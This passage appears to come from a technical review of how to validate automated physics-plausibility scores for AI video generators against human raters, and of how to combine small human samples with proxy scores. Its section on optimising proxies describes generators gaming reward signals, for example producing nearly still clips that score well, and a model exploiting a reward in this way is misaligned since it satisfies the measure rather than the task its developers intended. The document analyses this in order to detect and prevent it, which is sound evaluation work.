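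Chen and colleagues set both defaults to the values that agreed best with human scores. They describe only one set of human ratings, on 375 clips, and mention no held-out portion. As far as the paper shows, they tuned the settings on the same ratings they used for validation, so the reported agreement is likely somewhat too high. Picking the best of three values for each setting should have a modest effect across 375 clips, but the effect could be larger for a single dimension with 15 clips.

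The team also set by hand the cutoffs that the program uses to convert a physical error into a mark from 1 to 5, based on what the team considered a reasonable range. For momentum, an error below 30% earns a 5, below 60% a 4 and below 100% a 3. If the error is relative to the momentum before contact, the 60% pool clip gets a 4, and a collision that destroys 90% of the momentum gets a 3. Gao and colleagues' evaluator gives the same pool clip 20 out of 100, and the difference comes entirely from the conversion.

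Some cutoffs seem to give every generator nearly the same score. All twelve generator configurations in PVBench average between 2.90 and 3.10 for velocity and acceleration, and between 1.00 and 1.19 for angular velocity. Every generator may be equally bad at rotation, but measurement error larger than the cutoffs would produce the same scores. PVBench measures velocity error in metres per second, which requires a program to estimate the real size of a scene that exists only in the generated video.

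### Motion towards the camera

Ratios cancel an unknown scale only if the scale stays the same, and it changes when an object moves towards or away from the camera. The size of a displacement on screen is the real displacement divided by the distance from the camera, times a constant. Suppose a ball has fallen 1 unit when it is 1.10 units away, and 4 units when it has drifted to 1.20 away. The true ratio is 4, but the picture shows

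4 × 1.10/1.20 = 3.67.

Cui and colleagues score a ratio by dividing the smaller of the measured and expected values by the larger, so this ball would get 0.92 even though it follows the law exactly. To correct for this, they estimate how the ball's distance changes, using a depth model together with the ball's apparent width. They checked the method on motion-capture recordings, in which instruments had logged the ball's real position. The error in the depth ratio was 4.6%, compared with 12.5% when they assumed the distance stayed constant. They fit the correction without using the physical law or human scores, which makes this a cleaner validation than the one for PVBench. The method applies only to a single ball on a straight path in front of a fixed camera.

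Cui and colleagues use 594 starting images to test each law at several levels, from whether an event happens at all to whether two objects in one scene have the right numerical relation. The eight generators they tested did worse on relations between objects than on relations within one object's motion in 42 of 48 comparisons. In 77.2% of MiniMax-H3's videos and 73.7% of Seedance 2.5's, objects behaved more alike than the law predicts.

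The typical MiniMax-H3 video kept only 0.168 of the predicted difference on a logarithmic scale, and the typical Seedance video kept 0.330. If two pendulums with string lengths in a 1:2 ratio followed that pattern, the longer one would take 1.06 times as long to swing back and forth as the shorter one in MiniMax's clip and 1.12 times as long in Seedance's. Most viewers would see nothing wrong with either clip, although the law requires a ratio of 1.41.

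Two benchmarks could also score the same clip differently if they measure different parts of it. For both generators, agreement with each of four laws rose from the early part of the motion to the middle, and in six of the eight cases it then fell towards the end.

### Lost tracks and staged scenes

When a program can't follow an object in a clip, the benchmark still needs a score for that clip for the average. Suppose a generator makes ten clips and the program measures six of them, with a mean score of 0.80.

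| Rule for the four unmeasured clips | Used by | Generator's score |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | Chen and colleagues | 0.80 |
| Count them as zero | Gao and colleagues, for most tasks | 0.48 |
| Report the lowest and highest possible values | Cui and colleagues, for their joint score | 0.48 to 0.88 |

Leaving out untracked clips favours a generator whose worst videos are too broken to track. The effect is small in PVBench, where the evaluator skipped between 1% and 5% of the measurements for each configuration. Scoring untracked clips as zero treats a tracking failure as a physics failure. Reporting a range of scores is the most informative of the three options, though a range is awkward to put in a ranking.

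A video can obey physical law and still get a physics score of zero. All eight generators scored zero on the task with a stone frozen into floating ice. The evaluator awards a point only if it detects the ice melting and the water level falling by more than its measurement uncertainty. A correct clip with a small stone would also get zero, because the drop would be too small to measure.

Some laws predict differences too small for clips of this kind to show. Another task releases one pendulum from 15° and an identical one from 30°. The larger swing should take 1.3% longer, which is less than half a frame for a period of 30 frames. The task's formulas give 40 out of 100 to two pendulums with equal periods, and 87 to a pair whose periods differ by 3%, more than twice the correct amount. An error of one frame is therefore enough to change the score from one to the other.

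Some quantities aren't visible in the video. To score momentum, PVBench takes the mass ratio from the prompt, so a generator that ignores the stated weight loses points even if its motion would be correct for the masses it appears to show. Gao and colleagues score momentum in their collision task but not elasticity, although the prompt asks for an elastic collision.

Measurement also needs scenes arranged for it. Gao and colleagues generated the first frames with an image model, then revised the frames and prompts by hand until trial clips clearly showed the quantities to be measured. Each of the 40 tasks has its own measuring routine. The tasks cover a great deal of physics, but only as laboratory demonstrations, and none of the routines would work on a prompt like "friends play pool in a crowded bar".

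Even in a staged scene, a VLM usually decides whether the clip is fit to measure. In the Last Exam, Qwen3.6-27B rates each clip's temporal consistency, and the physics score counts only if that rating is at least 80 out of 100. MiniMax-H3's clips of a reflected laser beam averaged 70 on physics, but their final average was 49.82 because some of them failed this check. Cui and colleagues ask a VLM narrow questions, such as which of two objects landed first. On matched videos with known answers, the best-value model, GPT-6.1 Sol, gave exactly the right score for 95.3%. Such questions are far easier than judging a whole clip, and there may be little need to measure motion to check ordering and direction.

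### Scores from the inside of a frozen model

Internò and colleagues use a different kind of automated score, which needs neither an equation nor a staged scene. They start with an image encoder, a model that turns a picture into a long list of numbers. The encoder has learned only from still images and is "frozen", meaning that they don't train it further. Each frame of a video becomes a point in a space with many dimensions, and the whole video becomes a path through that space.

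GEOPHYS is based on the hypothesis that ordinary motion makes a smooth path and that impossible events put kinks in it. It measures how sharply the path bends from one step to the next, how much the bending and the step size vary, how abruptly the steps change, and how badly a simple linear formula predicts the next point. The turning angle is zero if three successive points lie on a straight line and 90° if the path turns a right angle at the middle point.

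The team tested the score on pairs of computer-rendered videos that differ only in one impossible event. The task is to pick the impossible video, so guessing gets 50%. Four encoders individually scored 78% to 81% on LikePhys and 59% to 62% on the harder IntPhys2. Using the answer from whichever encoder was most confident about each pair raised accuracy to 98.3% on LikePhys and 93.3% on IntPhys2, where people score 96.4%.

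The improvement on IntPhys2 is surprisingly large. If four independent encoders are each right about 60% of the time, a majority vote that breaks ties by chance is right about 66% of the time. At least one encoder is right 98% of the time, but the rule has to pick a correct one without knowing the answer. It could reach 93.3% only if the encoders' confidence tracked their correctness very closely, even though each encoder is barely better than guessing. Testing the rule on new pairs would show whether their confidence is that reliable.

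A benchmark builder also has only a single generated clip of unknown quality, with no matched clip to compare it to. The AUC reflects that situation better because it compares clips from different scenes. The most-confident rule had an AUC of 0.90 on LikePhys and 0.82 on IntPhys2, while single encoders had AUCs between 0.57 and 0.61 on IntPhys2.

Smoothness is also a poor measure of whether a clip obeys most physical laws. Internò and colleagues describe the score as a correlate of plausibility and point out that a video played backwards traces the same path, so a glass reassembling itself scores as smooth as one breaking. The 60% pool clip would probably pass, since both balls move steadily before and after contact. A clip in which nothing happens has the smoothest path of all. When the team used GEOPHYS to choose among MAGI-1's attempts, the Physics-IQ score rose from 50.0 to 64.5. But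 across the selection methods they compared, those with higher Physics-IQ scores tended to choose clips with less motion. The team interprets this as the removal of spurious movement. That may be right for Physics-IQ, where unwanted movement lowers the score, but other benchmarks would need a semantic adherence score alongside the smoothness score.

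## Tests a proxy must pass before it replaces human raters

Researchers usually support an automated proxy with a single figure for its agreement with human raters. A proxy can score well on that figure even if it responds to the generator's style instead of the physics, or works only on clips like those its designers tuned it on. The seven tests below catch most such problems. Researchers have not agreed on pass marks for them, so the ones given here are proposals.

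| Test | Procedure | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement within one generator | Compute AUC or correlation on each generator's clips separately, then average | The 95% interval lies wholly above chance |
| Human level | Compare the proxy and a spare rater with the same panel of raters | The proxy matches the panel at least as well as the spare rater does |
| Law by law | Repeat the comparison for each law, with about 140 clips per law | Every law that gets its own score reaches the spare rater's level |
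| New generators | Leave one generator out of all tuning and test on it, then retest on new releases | Agreement drops no more than chance would explain |
| Control clips | Score real footage, correct simulations, and simulations with one violation | The proxy accepts 95% of the correct clips and detects violations as small as raters do |
| Clips that avoid the test | Add frozen clips and clips in which the event never happens | None of them earns credit for the law |
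| Optimisation | Select clips or train with the proxy, and have people rate the results at each stage | Human ratings rise along with the proxy |

### Agreement within one generator's clips

Suppose four generators make five clips each, and raters pass or fail every clip on one physical law. Each row below lists one generator's clips from highest to lowest proxy score.

| Generator | Proxy scores | Raters' verdicts, in the same order | Pass rate |
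|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.86, 0.83, 0.80, 0.77, 0.74 | pass, pass, fail, pass, pass | 80% |
| B | 0.66, 0.63, 0.60, 0.57, 0.54 | pass, fail, pass, fail, pass | 60% |
| C | 0.46, 0.43, 0.40, 0.37, 0.34 | fail, pass, fail, pass, fail | 40% |
| D | 0.26, 0.23, 0.20, 0.17, 0.14 | fail, fail, pass, fail, fail | 20% |

The proxy's average for each of the four generators equals that generator's pass rate, so it ranks them perfectly. Across all 20 clips there are 100 pairs of a passed clip and a failed one. The proxy puts 75 of them in the right order, for an AUC of 0.75, which is as good as most VLM judges. But within each generator it orders exactly half the pairs correctly, so it is no better than chance for choosing between a passed clip and a failed one from the same generator. Generator A's failed clip, for example, scores below two of its passed clips and above the other two.

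A real proxy could behave like this if it responded to picture quality, and generators with sharper pictures also tended to have better physics.

In PhysicsLENS, Milkey and colleagues tested whether their evaluator does more than recognize which generator made a clip. They compared it with a baseline that gives every clip its generator's average human rating. On the clips with hidden properties, such as thick tea, the baseline's AUC for plausibility was 0.72, while the full evaluator, which combines the answers of ten VLMs with measurements of motion, reached 0.71. The baseline can't distinguish two clips from the same generator, so its AUC within a generator is 0.5, while the evaluator's is 0.67. With about 30 such clips per generator, the 95% interval around 0.67 runs from roughly 0.56 to 0.78, so the evaluator passes this test only narrowly.

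The evidence is weaker for the hidden properties. The VLMs alone had a mean AUC of 0.57 for whether a clip followed its property. Adding the motion measurements raised it to 0.70, slightly above the generator baseline's 0.68. MAGI's nearly still clips almost never showed the property, so measuring motion may have helped mainly by identifying those clips. Milkey and colleagues warn that the agreement doesn't establish that the evaluator can judge a particular clip's hidden property.

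The baseline takes almost no extra work because it uses ratings the builder already has. Any agreement figure that pools several generators should appear beside the baseline.

### Agreement compared with a person's

A correlation of 0.77 looks mediocre next to 1, but people don't reach 1 either. If two sets of scores have intraclass correlations ICC₁ and ICC₂ and independent errors, the correlation to expect between them is

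√(ICC₁ × ICC₂).

On PVBench's figures, reliability is 0.89 for the ten-rater panel, 0.71 for three raters and 0.45 for one. A new rater should therefore correlate with the panel at about √(0.45 × 0.89) = 0.63, and the average of three new raters at about 0.80. Chen and colleagues' automated scores correlate with the panel at 0.77, which would put them above one trained rater and slightly below the average of three.

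That is better than the raw figure suggests, though the team appears to have tuned on the same human ratings, which favours the proxy a little. Some of the raters' disagreement may also come from differences in strictness, which lower an ICC but not a correlation, so a new rater might do better than 0.63.

Agreement between human raters also depends on the question. In *SoliReward* (Lian, Zhong and colleagues, 2025), five annotators agreed 77% of the time when they passed or failed single clips, and 55% when they compared two clips. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as Cohen's kappa does, was 0.49 for single clips and 0.35 for comparisons. A proxy that gives pass-fail verdicts should therefore be compared with the pass-fail figure. PhysicsLENS has only one rating per clip, so nobody can tell how close its evaluator's 0.71 is to human agreement.

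A proxy should not match human raters where they are wrong, as most people would be about the 60% pool clip. For laws that predict a number, the proxy therefore also needs to be tested on clips with known answers.

### Each law separately

Pooling laws can mislead in the same way as pooling generators, so PVBench's overall correlation of 0.77 is weak evidence about any one law. Its correlations for individual laws are too imprecise to make up for this, because each comes from only 15 clips. Measuring a correlation of about 0.64 to within 0.1 takes about 140 clips. For twelve laws, that is 1,680 clips, or about 5,000 labels with three raters per clip, twice the stated size of T2VPhysBench. A builder who can't collect that many labels can test the proxy on three or four laws and keep human raters for the others.

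PhysicsLENS shows why a proxy should be tested on each kind of violation separately. Adding motion measurements to a single VLM raised its average AUC for detecting violations from 0.58 to 0.72. Detection improved for five of the seven families of violation but stayed the same for momentum and got worse for fluids, so the average would mislead someone building a momentum benchmark.

### Generators and versions the proxy has not met

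Builders often tune an evaluator on some of their clips and test it on the rest, but how they divide the clips matters. Milkey and colleagues kept all versions of a scene in the same part, so the evaluator was not tuned on any test scene. It was tuned on clips from all four generators, though, so the test doesn't show how well it would work on a new one. Testing that would mean tuning on three generators, testing on the fourth, and repeating this until each has been left out once.

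Lian and colleagues ran a stricter test. They trained a scoring model on 250,000 in-house videos that people had passed or failed, then tested it on in-house videos and on 50,000 clips from other developers' generators. Its accuracy on physics and deformed subjects was 78.5% in-house and 80.1% on the other clips. On semantic adherence, or whether a clip matched its prompt, accuracy fell from 79.0% to 60.3%, slightly below VideoPhy's older judge. A builder therefore can't assume that accuracy on other generators' videos will hold for semantic adherence because it holds for physics, or the reverse.

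A proxy's scores also depend on which VLM it uses. Chen and colleagues replaced the VLM in PVBench's evaluator with two others, and the correlations between the three versions' scores ranged from 0.71 to 0.84. At 0.71, nearly half of the variation in one version's scores is unrelated to the other's, though Chen and colleagues interpret the correlations as evidence of robustness. A builder who changes the VLM partway through a ranking therefore needs to rescore the old clips. Agreement between VLMs is also weak evidence of agreement with people, since the VLMs may share the same leniency.

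### Clips whose answer is known

Zhang and colleagues mixed real footage with faulty generated clips in Physion-Eval, so evaluators can measure how often a proxy raises false alarms on the real footage. But real and generated clips differ in more than physics. A program that detected only the texture of generated video could separate them perfectly, with a Youden's J of 1, without assessing motion.

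Simulation avoids this problem, because one program can render the same scene with and without a violation. Gao and colleagues tested only animations of correct physics, which scored close to full marks. But they bypassed the VLM check that normally decides whether a physics score counts, so the result does not show how often the complete evaluator would reject a correct clip. If a complete evaluator accepted 60 out of 60 correct clips, its true false-alarm rate would probably be below 5%.

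The other half is a set of clips with violations of increasing size, such as the simulated cart collisions suggested earlier for testing raters. Two published scoring rules would give those clips very different results:

| Speed of the joined pair | Excess momentum | Gao and colleagues' collision formula (0 to 1) | PVBench's momentum mark (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (correct) | 0% | 1.00 | 5 |
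| 55% | 10% | 0.50 | 5 |
| 60% | 20% | 0.33 | 5 |
| 70% | 40% | 0.20 | 4 |
| 85% | 70% | 0.13 | 3 |

Both rules rank the clips sensibly, so a correlation would not reveal a problem with either. But PVBench's rule ignores errors below 30%, so a benchmark that uses it can't support claims about smaller errors. If raters see the same clips, the builder also learns whether the proxy or the raters detect violations at smaller error sizes.

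Simulated clips look cleaner than generated ones, which makes them easier to track. Passing them through a generator's tokenizer would make them look more realistic, but *The Latent Clock* found that tokenizers can change the speed of a rebound, so the builder would have to measure the motion again afterwards.

### Clips that avoid the test

In one PhysicsLENS example, a rater gave full marks for plausibility to a MAGI clip in which the robot hardly moves. The rater followed the form, which covers only visible physics. A proxy that agreed perfectly with these ratings would also give high scores to clips with little motion. Agreement tests can't detect this fault because the proxy and the raters share it.

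Some proxies give higher scores to still clips even when rater bias plays no part. WMReward uses V-JEPA 2, a model that predicts the features of upcoming frames from earlier ones, and scores a clip by how well the prediction matches. A scene that barely changes is easy to predict. *SPAR* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Physics-IQ in which a porcelain statue should turn on a rotating base while its shadow changes. Given the same three clips, WMReward and GEOPHYS, the smoothness score, both selected one in which the statue hardly turned.

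SPAR, released in November 2026, tries to remove this preference. It repeats the clip's first frame to make one static clip and its middle frame to make another, then measures how badly V-JEPA 2 predicts each. The basic score is

score = prediction error on the static clips − prediction error on the real clip.

The subtraction accounts for scenes whose content makes them easy to predict. In the statue example, SPAR chose the clip with the smooth rotation.

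Under this formula, a frozen clip scores exactly 0 because it is identical to its static copies. A moving clip scores higher only if V-JEPA 2 predicts its motion better than it predicts a still picture. A builder should check how often this happens by adding a frozen copy of each clip to the candidates.

Every proxy should be tested on frozen copies, which are trivial to make, and on clips in which the pool balls miss each other or the carts never meet. A proxy passes if it returns "not tested" or gives these clips a failing score for adherence, separate from physics. It fails if it gives a high physics score without doing either, even if the raters gave the same score.

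### What happens when someone optimises the proxy

Developers can use a proxy as a reward, adjusting a generator so that its clips score higher. The proxy may then stop agreeing with human raters, because its agreement was measured on clips the generator made before the adjustment.

Suppose 2% of a generator's clips are nearly still. The proxy scores these 0.95 on average, but human raters fail them all because the prompted event doesn't happen. The other 98% average 0.50 on the proxy, and raters pass 40% of them. In a validation set of 100 clips, the two still ones barely affect the agreement between the proxy and the raters. Training the generator on the proxy favours high-scoring clips, so suppose it raises the share of still clips to 60%. With the same proxy, the average score then rises from 0.51 to 0.77, while the human pass rate falls from 39% to 16%.

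Something close to this happened in Le, Zhu and colleagues' *What about gravity in video generation?* (2025), which introduces a training method called NewtonRewards. The method uses optical flow, an estimate of how far each part of the picture moves between frames. An object under constant force gains the same speed in every frame, so its flow should satisfy

flow(t+1) − 2 × flow(t) + flow(t−1) = 0.

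The equation tests only whether the acceleration is constant, not whether it has the right value. A falling ball that moves 2, 4 and then 6 pixels in successive frames gives 6 − 8 + 2 = 0. A ball that drifts down at a steady 4 pixels per frame also gives 0, and so does one that hangs in the air.

When Le and colleagues trained with this rule alone, the vertical error fell 71%, from 0.001142 to 0.000331. The average speed in the clips also fell by two-thirds, from 0.1017 to 0.0339, as objects vanished or barely moved. Slowing everything to a third of its speed cuts the error to a ninth if the error is squared, as in the team's formula, and to a third if it isn't. The loss of motion could explain all or nearly all of the apparent improvement in physics.

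Le and colleagues prevented this with a second rule, which compares the visual features of each generated clip with those of a simulation of the same scene. If an object vanishes, the clip no longer matches the simulation, so the shortcut stops working. They report that training with both rules gave better results than earlier training methods on visual and physical measures, including for heights, speeds and friction outside the training range. The second rule limits the method to scenes that someone has simulated, in this case objects falling, flying or sliding on a ramp.

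They also argue that neither people nor VLM judges can evaluate physical constraints precisely, which is a fair reason to train on measurements. People would still notice if an object vanished, so human ratings remain a useful check on a reward based on measurements.

Learned judges have a different weakness. Developers commonly train them on pairs of better and worse clips, rewarding them for widening the gap between the two scores. Lian and colleagues point out that this puts no limit on how far one good clip can score above another. A judge may therefore give extreme scores to a few good clips that share some irrelevant feature, and a generator trained on that judge will learn to produce the feature. They add pairs in which both clips passed and penalise any difference in score. This reduces the extreme scores, but a judge that is wrong about which clips are good will still train the generator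 towards the wrong ones.

The most direct test of a proxy is to have people rate the output at each stage of training. *Training and Benchmarking Code Generation for Physics-Inspired Animations* (2026) did this for models that write programs to draw animations. During training, three VLMs voted on 4 to 12 questions about each scene, and different VLMs did the final scoring. For the smaller model, people also rated the output before training and after each of the two training stages, which took about 30 hours per model.

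For the larger model, people and VLMs agreed on 86.9% of verdicts at the end of training, and the team found no clear evidence of reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in the reward). But an agreement rate doesn't show whether the errors were mostly wrongful passes or wrongful failures. If the VLMs passed 80% of the animations and every disagreement was a wrongful pass, people would have passed only about 67%. Builders should count the two kinds of error separately.

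Choosing the highest-scoring clip from several attempts is a milder form of optimisation. Zhang, Wang and colleagues had MiniMax-H3 make three clips for each prompt and compared four ways of choosing one. Twenty people each rated clips from six of the 15 scenes, so each clip received eight ratings. They rated physics and whether the event took place on separate five-point scales.

| How the clip was chosen | Physics-IQ Verified (0 to 100) | Raters on physics | Raters on the event |
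|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 40.59 | 3.66 | 3.84 |
| GEOPHYS | 42.62 | 3.70 | 3.82 |
| WMReward | 42.88 | 4.00 | 4.21 |
| SPAR | 44.47 | 4.08 | 4.32 |

GEOPHYS gained two points on the automated benchmark and almost nothing with human raters. WMReward and SPAR gained on both, which is encouraging evidence that a proxy can improve what people see. SPAR beat WMReward on physics by only 10 rating points in total across 120 ratings. The study's totals imply that in 12 of the 15 scenes the four methods chose a total of only two different clips, so SPAR and WMReward probably often chose the same one.

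Fifteen scenes are few for comparisons this close. If the gap between two methods varies from scene to scene with a standard deviation of one point, the average gap has a standard error of 0.26 points. Adding more raters per scene would hardly reduce this error.

Choosing from more attempts is a harder test of a proxy. When Zhang, Wang and colleagues increased the number of attempts from one to seven with a different generator, Wan 2.2, the Physics-IQ Verified score of the clips SPAR chose rose from 30.79 to 33.76. That score is automated, and the human study stops at three attempts. A builder should have people rate the clips the proxy chooses from one, four, sixteen and sixty-four attempts, and stop trusting the proxy once human ratings level off or fall.

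### Ranking generators or diagnosing laws

Many people use a benchmark only to choose a generator. The invented proxy in the first example would fully meet that need, even though it is useless within each generator. Random errors on single clips largely cancel when scores are averaged over hundreds of clips. A proxy can also score a new generator on the day it is released, while the generator-average baseline needs human ratings first. On this view, testing a proxy within one generator and on each law separately demands more than most users need.

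The SPAR study allows a rough check of how well proxies rank generators. The table below compares its human ratings of physics with four automated scores for five generators. GPT-6 Sol and AutoEval scored physics on the hard prompts of VideoPhy-2.

| Generator | Raters (1 to 5) | Physics-IQ Verified | GPT-6 Sol (1 to 5) | AutoEval (1 to 5) | PhyGenBench (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-H3 | 3.66 | 40.59 | 4.54 | 3.51 | 62.08 |
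| HunyuanVideo-1.5 | 2.54 | 34.83 | 4.41 | 3.38 | 65.83 |
| Cosmos3-Nano | 2.42 | 33.07 | 4.42 | 3.72 | 56.46 |
| Wan2.2-TI2V-5B | 2.21 | 30.79 | 4.03 | 3.47 | 63.75 |
| CogVideoX1.5-5B | 1.66 | 17.97 | 3.90 | 3.46 | 60.83 |

Physics-IQ Verified ranks the five models in the same order as the raters, which has a 1 in 120 probability of happening by chance. GPT-6 Sol swaps one pair, by 0.01 points. AutoEval ranks HunyuanVideo last, although people ranked it second. PhyGenBench ranks HunyuanVideo above MiniMax-H3, which people rated more than a point higher. The raters saw only 15 scenes drawn from all three benchmarks, so some of the mismatch may come from the prompts. Still, AutoEval and PhyGenBench would have misled a user who needed only a ranking.

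A proxy can rank methods correctly and still be wrong about how many clips pass. GPT-6 Sol and AutoEval both ranked SPAR's choices above those of WMReward and GEOPHYS. Of the clips SPAR chose, however, GPT-6 Sol passed 62.78% on both prompt and physics, while AutoEval passed 9.44%. Someone deciding whether a generator is good enough to train a robot needs to know which pass rate is closer to the truth.

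A proxy can also rank generators well for the wrong reason. If it responds to picture quality, it will rank them correctly until it has to score one with excellent pictures and poor physics, which is largely what a benchmark of physical law exists to catch. Even users who only want a ranking therefore need the test on unseen generators. They also need the test with frozen clips, because without it a generator that avoids motion would rank near the top.

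A developer trying to fix collisions needs to know not only how models rank, but whether the new version conserves momentum better than the old one, and clips from the two versions may look almost the same. The proxy then has to distinguish similar clips on a single law, where the evidence for existing proxies is weakest. A momentum score should pass the tests within one generator and on momentum alone, and should also detect small violations in simulated collisions. Until a proxy does this, its users can reasonably publish a ranking from it, but should leave scores for separate laws to human raters or to measurements that have passed.

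## Combining a small human sample with automated scores

A proxy that fails some of these tests can still reduce the number of clips that people have to score. The builder scores every clip with the proxy, has people score a random sample of them, and uses the sample to estimate and remove the proxy's average error. Survey statisticians have long made similar corrections. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) gave the approach its current name and extended it from averages to medians and regression coefficients.

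### Correcting the proxy's average

Suppose people label n clips, and another N clips have only a proxy score. The estimate of the generator's average human score is

estimate = average proxy score on the N unlabeled clips + average of (human score − proxy score) on the n labeled clips.

The second term, the correction, is unbiased however poor the proxy is. The labeled clips are a random sample, so over repeated samples the proxy's average error on them is the same as on the rest. If a proxy passes every clip and people pass 40 of the 100 labeled ones, the proxy's average is 1, the correction is −0.60, and the estimate is 0.40, the same as the human labels alone would give.

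A poor proxy affects the width of the interval. Writing Y for the human score and f for the proxy's,

variance = Var(f)/N + Var(Y − f)/n.

With many unlabeled clips the first term is small, and the precision depends on how much the proxy's error varies from clip to clip. If the proxy scores every clip 0.3 too high, the correction removes the error completely. If it passes or fails each clip at random with equal probability, and human scorers pass 40% of clips, Var(Y) is 0.24 and Var(Y − f) is 0.49, so using the proxy roughly doubles the variance.

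Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solved this by giving the proxy a weight, λ:

estimate = average human score on the labeled clips + λ × (average proxy score on the unlabeled clips − average proxy score on the labeled clips).

Setting λ to 1 gives the first formula, and setting it to 0 removes the proxy. The best value is Cov(Y, f) / ((1 + n/N) × Var(f)), which the builder estimates from the scores. With a large enough sample, the tuned estimate is never less precise than human scores alone.

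### One generator and 1,000 clips

Suppose a generator makes 1,000 clips for a set of prompts, and a yes-or-no proxy scores them all. People label 100 chosen at random.

| | Proxy passes | Proxy fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People pass | 34 | 6 | 40 |
| People fail | 14 | 46 | 60 |
| Total | 48 | 52 | 100 |

The proxy passes 477 of the other 900 clips, or 53%. On the labeled clips it passes 48% and people pass 40%, so the untuned correction is −8 points and the estimate is 45%.

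For the tuned version, the covariance is 0.34 − 0.40 × 0.48 = 0.148 and the proxy's variance is about 0.25. This gives λ = 0.148 / (1.11 × 0.25) = 0.53 and an estimate of 0.40 + 0.53 × (0.53 − 0.48) = 0.427.

| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy alone, 1,000 clips | 52.5% | 49.4% to 55.6% |
| People alone, 100 clips | 40.0% | 30.4% to 49.6% |
| Untuned correction | 45.0% | 35.8% to 54.2% |
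| Tuned correction | 42.7% | 34.8% to 50.5% |

The interval from the proxy alone is the narrowest but the least trustworthy, because it leaves out the proxy's bias. The untuned correction is hardly more precise than the human scores alone. The tuned correction is as precise as using about 149 labeled clips without a proxy.

A simpler calculation gives the same 42.7%. People passed 71% of the clips that the proxy passed and 12% of those it failed. Applying these rates to the proxy's 525 passes and 475 failures gives about 427 passes out of 1,000 clips. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) show in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, for yes-or-no scores, the tuned correction is the most precise one available in large samples.

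A test on real data gave a similar gain. In *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference*, Merad, Martinon and Raki (2026) estimated how often an AI assistant behaved unsafely in 568 conversations that experts had labeled. They hid all but 100 labels and used a language model as the judge. The judge overstated the risk by about 13 points, and its scores had a correlation of 0.59 with the experts' labels. Combined with the judge's scores, the 100 labels were as informative as 143 to 157 expert labels alone, depending on the method.

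### How many labels a proxy saves

With the best λ, the variance formula that Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, use for planning studies can be rearranged as

variance = Var(Y) × [(1 − ρ²)/n + ρ²/(n + N)],

where ρ is the correlation between the proxy's scores and the human scores. The part of the variation that the proxy predicts averages out over all the clips, and the rest averages out only over the labeled ones. When the unlabeled clips far outnumber the labeled ones, the second term disappears and the builder needs 1/(1 − ρ²) times fewer labeled clips. The table applies this to correlations given earlier.

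| Correlation | Proxy | Labeled clips that match 100 without a proxy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.92 | WBench's judge on its own kind of clips | 15 |
| 0.77 | PVBench's automated physics scores | 41 |
| 0.61 | Gemini 3.7 Flash on physics in robot clips | 63 |
| 0.48 | PQSG | 77 |
| 0.41 | WBench's judge on robot and hand clips | 83 |
| 0.14 | PVBench's direct VLM scores | 98 |

A correlation of 0.77 therefore cuts the labeled clips by a factor of about 2.5, while 0.14 saves almost nothing.

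Using a proxy reduces the number of labels needed but requires making more clips. Without a proxy, distinguishing pass rates of 0.42 and 0.35 takes about 760 labeled clips per generator. With a correlation of 0.77 and 1,000 unlabeled clips, it takes about 450. That saves 310 labeled clips, but the generator has to make 1,450 clips in total, 690 more. At VideoPhy-2's 76 cents a clip, the saving is about $236 in rater pay. If each clip takes an hour to generate, the extra clips take 29 days on one machine. The trade is much better when each label takes a lot of rater time. If three raters fill in the five-minute frame-counting form for each clip, labeling 310 fewer clips saves about 78 hours of their time.

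### Why published correlations overstate the saving

The ρ in the formula is the Pearson correlation between human and automated scores of individual clips, within the group whose average the builder wants. Published correlations usually differ from this in at least one way.

PVBench's 0.77 is a Spearman correlation between the proxy and the average of ten raters' scores. If only one rater labels each clip, more of the variation in the human scores is noise, which no proxy can predict. If we treat 0.77 as a Pearson correlation and use PVBench's agreement figures, the correlation with a single rater would be about 0.77 × √(0.45/0.89), or 0.55. The saving would then fall from a factor of 2.5 to 1.4.

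Pooling generators can create a correlation that doesn't help estimate any single generator's pass rate. The invented proxy that ranked four generators perfectly but couldn't rank any one generator's clips has a pooled correlation of 0.44, which suggests a saving of 19%. Within each generator its correlation is exactly zero, so it saves nothing. *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation* (2018), an early study of this kind of correction for generated text, found the same problem in practice. The automatic score agreed well with people about whole systems, but its correlation with their judgments of single outputs was 0.31, so the correction cut costs by only about 10%, as 0.31² predicts.

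Some papers report AUC instead of correlation. Within one generator, Milkey and colleagues' evaluator had an AUC of 0.67 for plausibility on clips with hidden properties, and 0.76 for completing the task. If scores follow bell curves and half the clips pass, these AUCs correspond to correlations of about 0.30 and 0.45, which would reduce the human scoring needed by 9% and 20%.

The same caution applies to each law. PVBench's correlation for momentum, 0.64, rests on so few clips that the saving could be anything from 4% to 81%. That range is too wide for planning a study, so a builder should estimate the correlation from a pilot on the same generator and law.

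Comparing two generators on the same prompts depends on another correlation, the one between the difference in their proxy scores and the difference in their human scores. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) shows that the share of labels saved is about the square of this correlation. A proxy that mainly detects which prompts are harder may predict each generator's scores well, but subtracting one generator's score from the other's largely cancels prompt difficulty, so most of the saving is lost.

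Gao, Sicilia and Shi tested the method on six sets of machine translations. In at least 92% of comparisons, the estimate was less precise when the two systems translated different texts, which supports giving every video generator the same prompts. When they used a language-model judge without human correction, the 95% intervals contained the true difference only about 30% of the time.

### Where to spend the labels

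Before anyone labels a clip, the builder can also use the proxy to choose a more balanced sample. In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) sorted outputs into ten bins by automatic score and labeled the same share of each bin. They averaged the human scores, weighting each bin by its size. On three sets of human preferences between pairs of answers, a sample drawn without these bins had a mean squared error 7% to 62% higher than the binned sample.

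Correcting the estimate with the proxy added little once the sample had been drawn by bins. Even the best possible fixed linear correction lowered the error by only 1% to 5%. Both steps use the same information, so a benchmark builder who samples by bins can often skip the correction. Using too many bins can make the estimate worse when labels are scarce. In one case with 100 labels and 40 bins, 30 of the bins got only two labels each, and using 20 bins gave a better estimate.

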